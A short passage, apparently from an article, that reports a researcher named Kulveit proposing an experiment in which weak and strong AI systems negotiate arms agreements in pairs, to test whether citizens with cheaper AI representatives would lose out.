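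Kulveit, another of the paper's authors, asks whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. His research group tried to study something close to this by having AI systems bargain with each other, but it cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of money. Researchers could have AI systems negotiate an arms agreement in pairs of two weak systems, two strong ones, and one of each. If the strong pairs agreed more often than the weak pairs, and the weaker system in a mixed pair still got nearly half of the benefits, Kulveit would have much less reason to doubt AI advisers and representatives. If the weaker system's share fell steadily as the gap in ability widened, citizens with cheap AI representatives would have good reason to worry about governments and companies with expensive ones.
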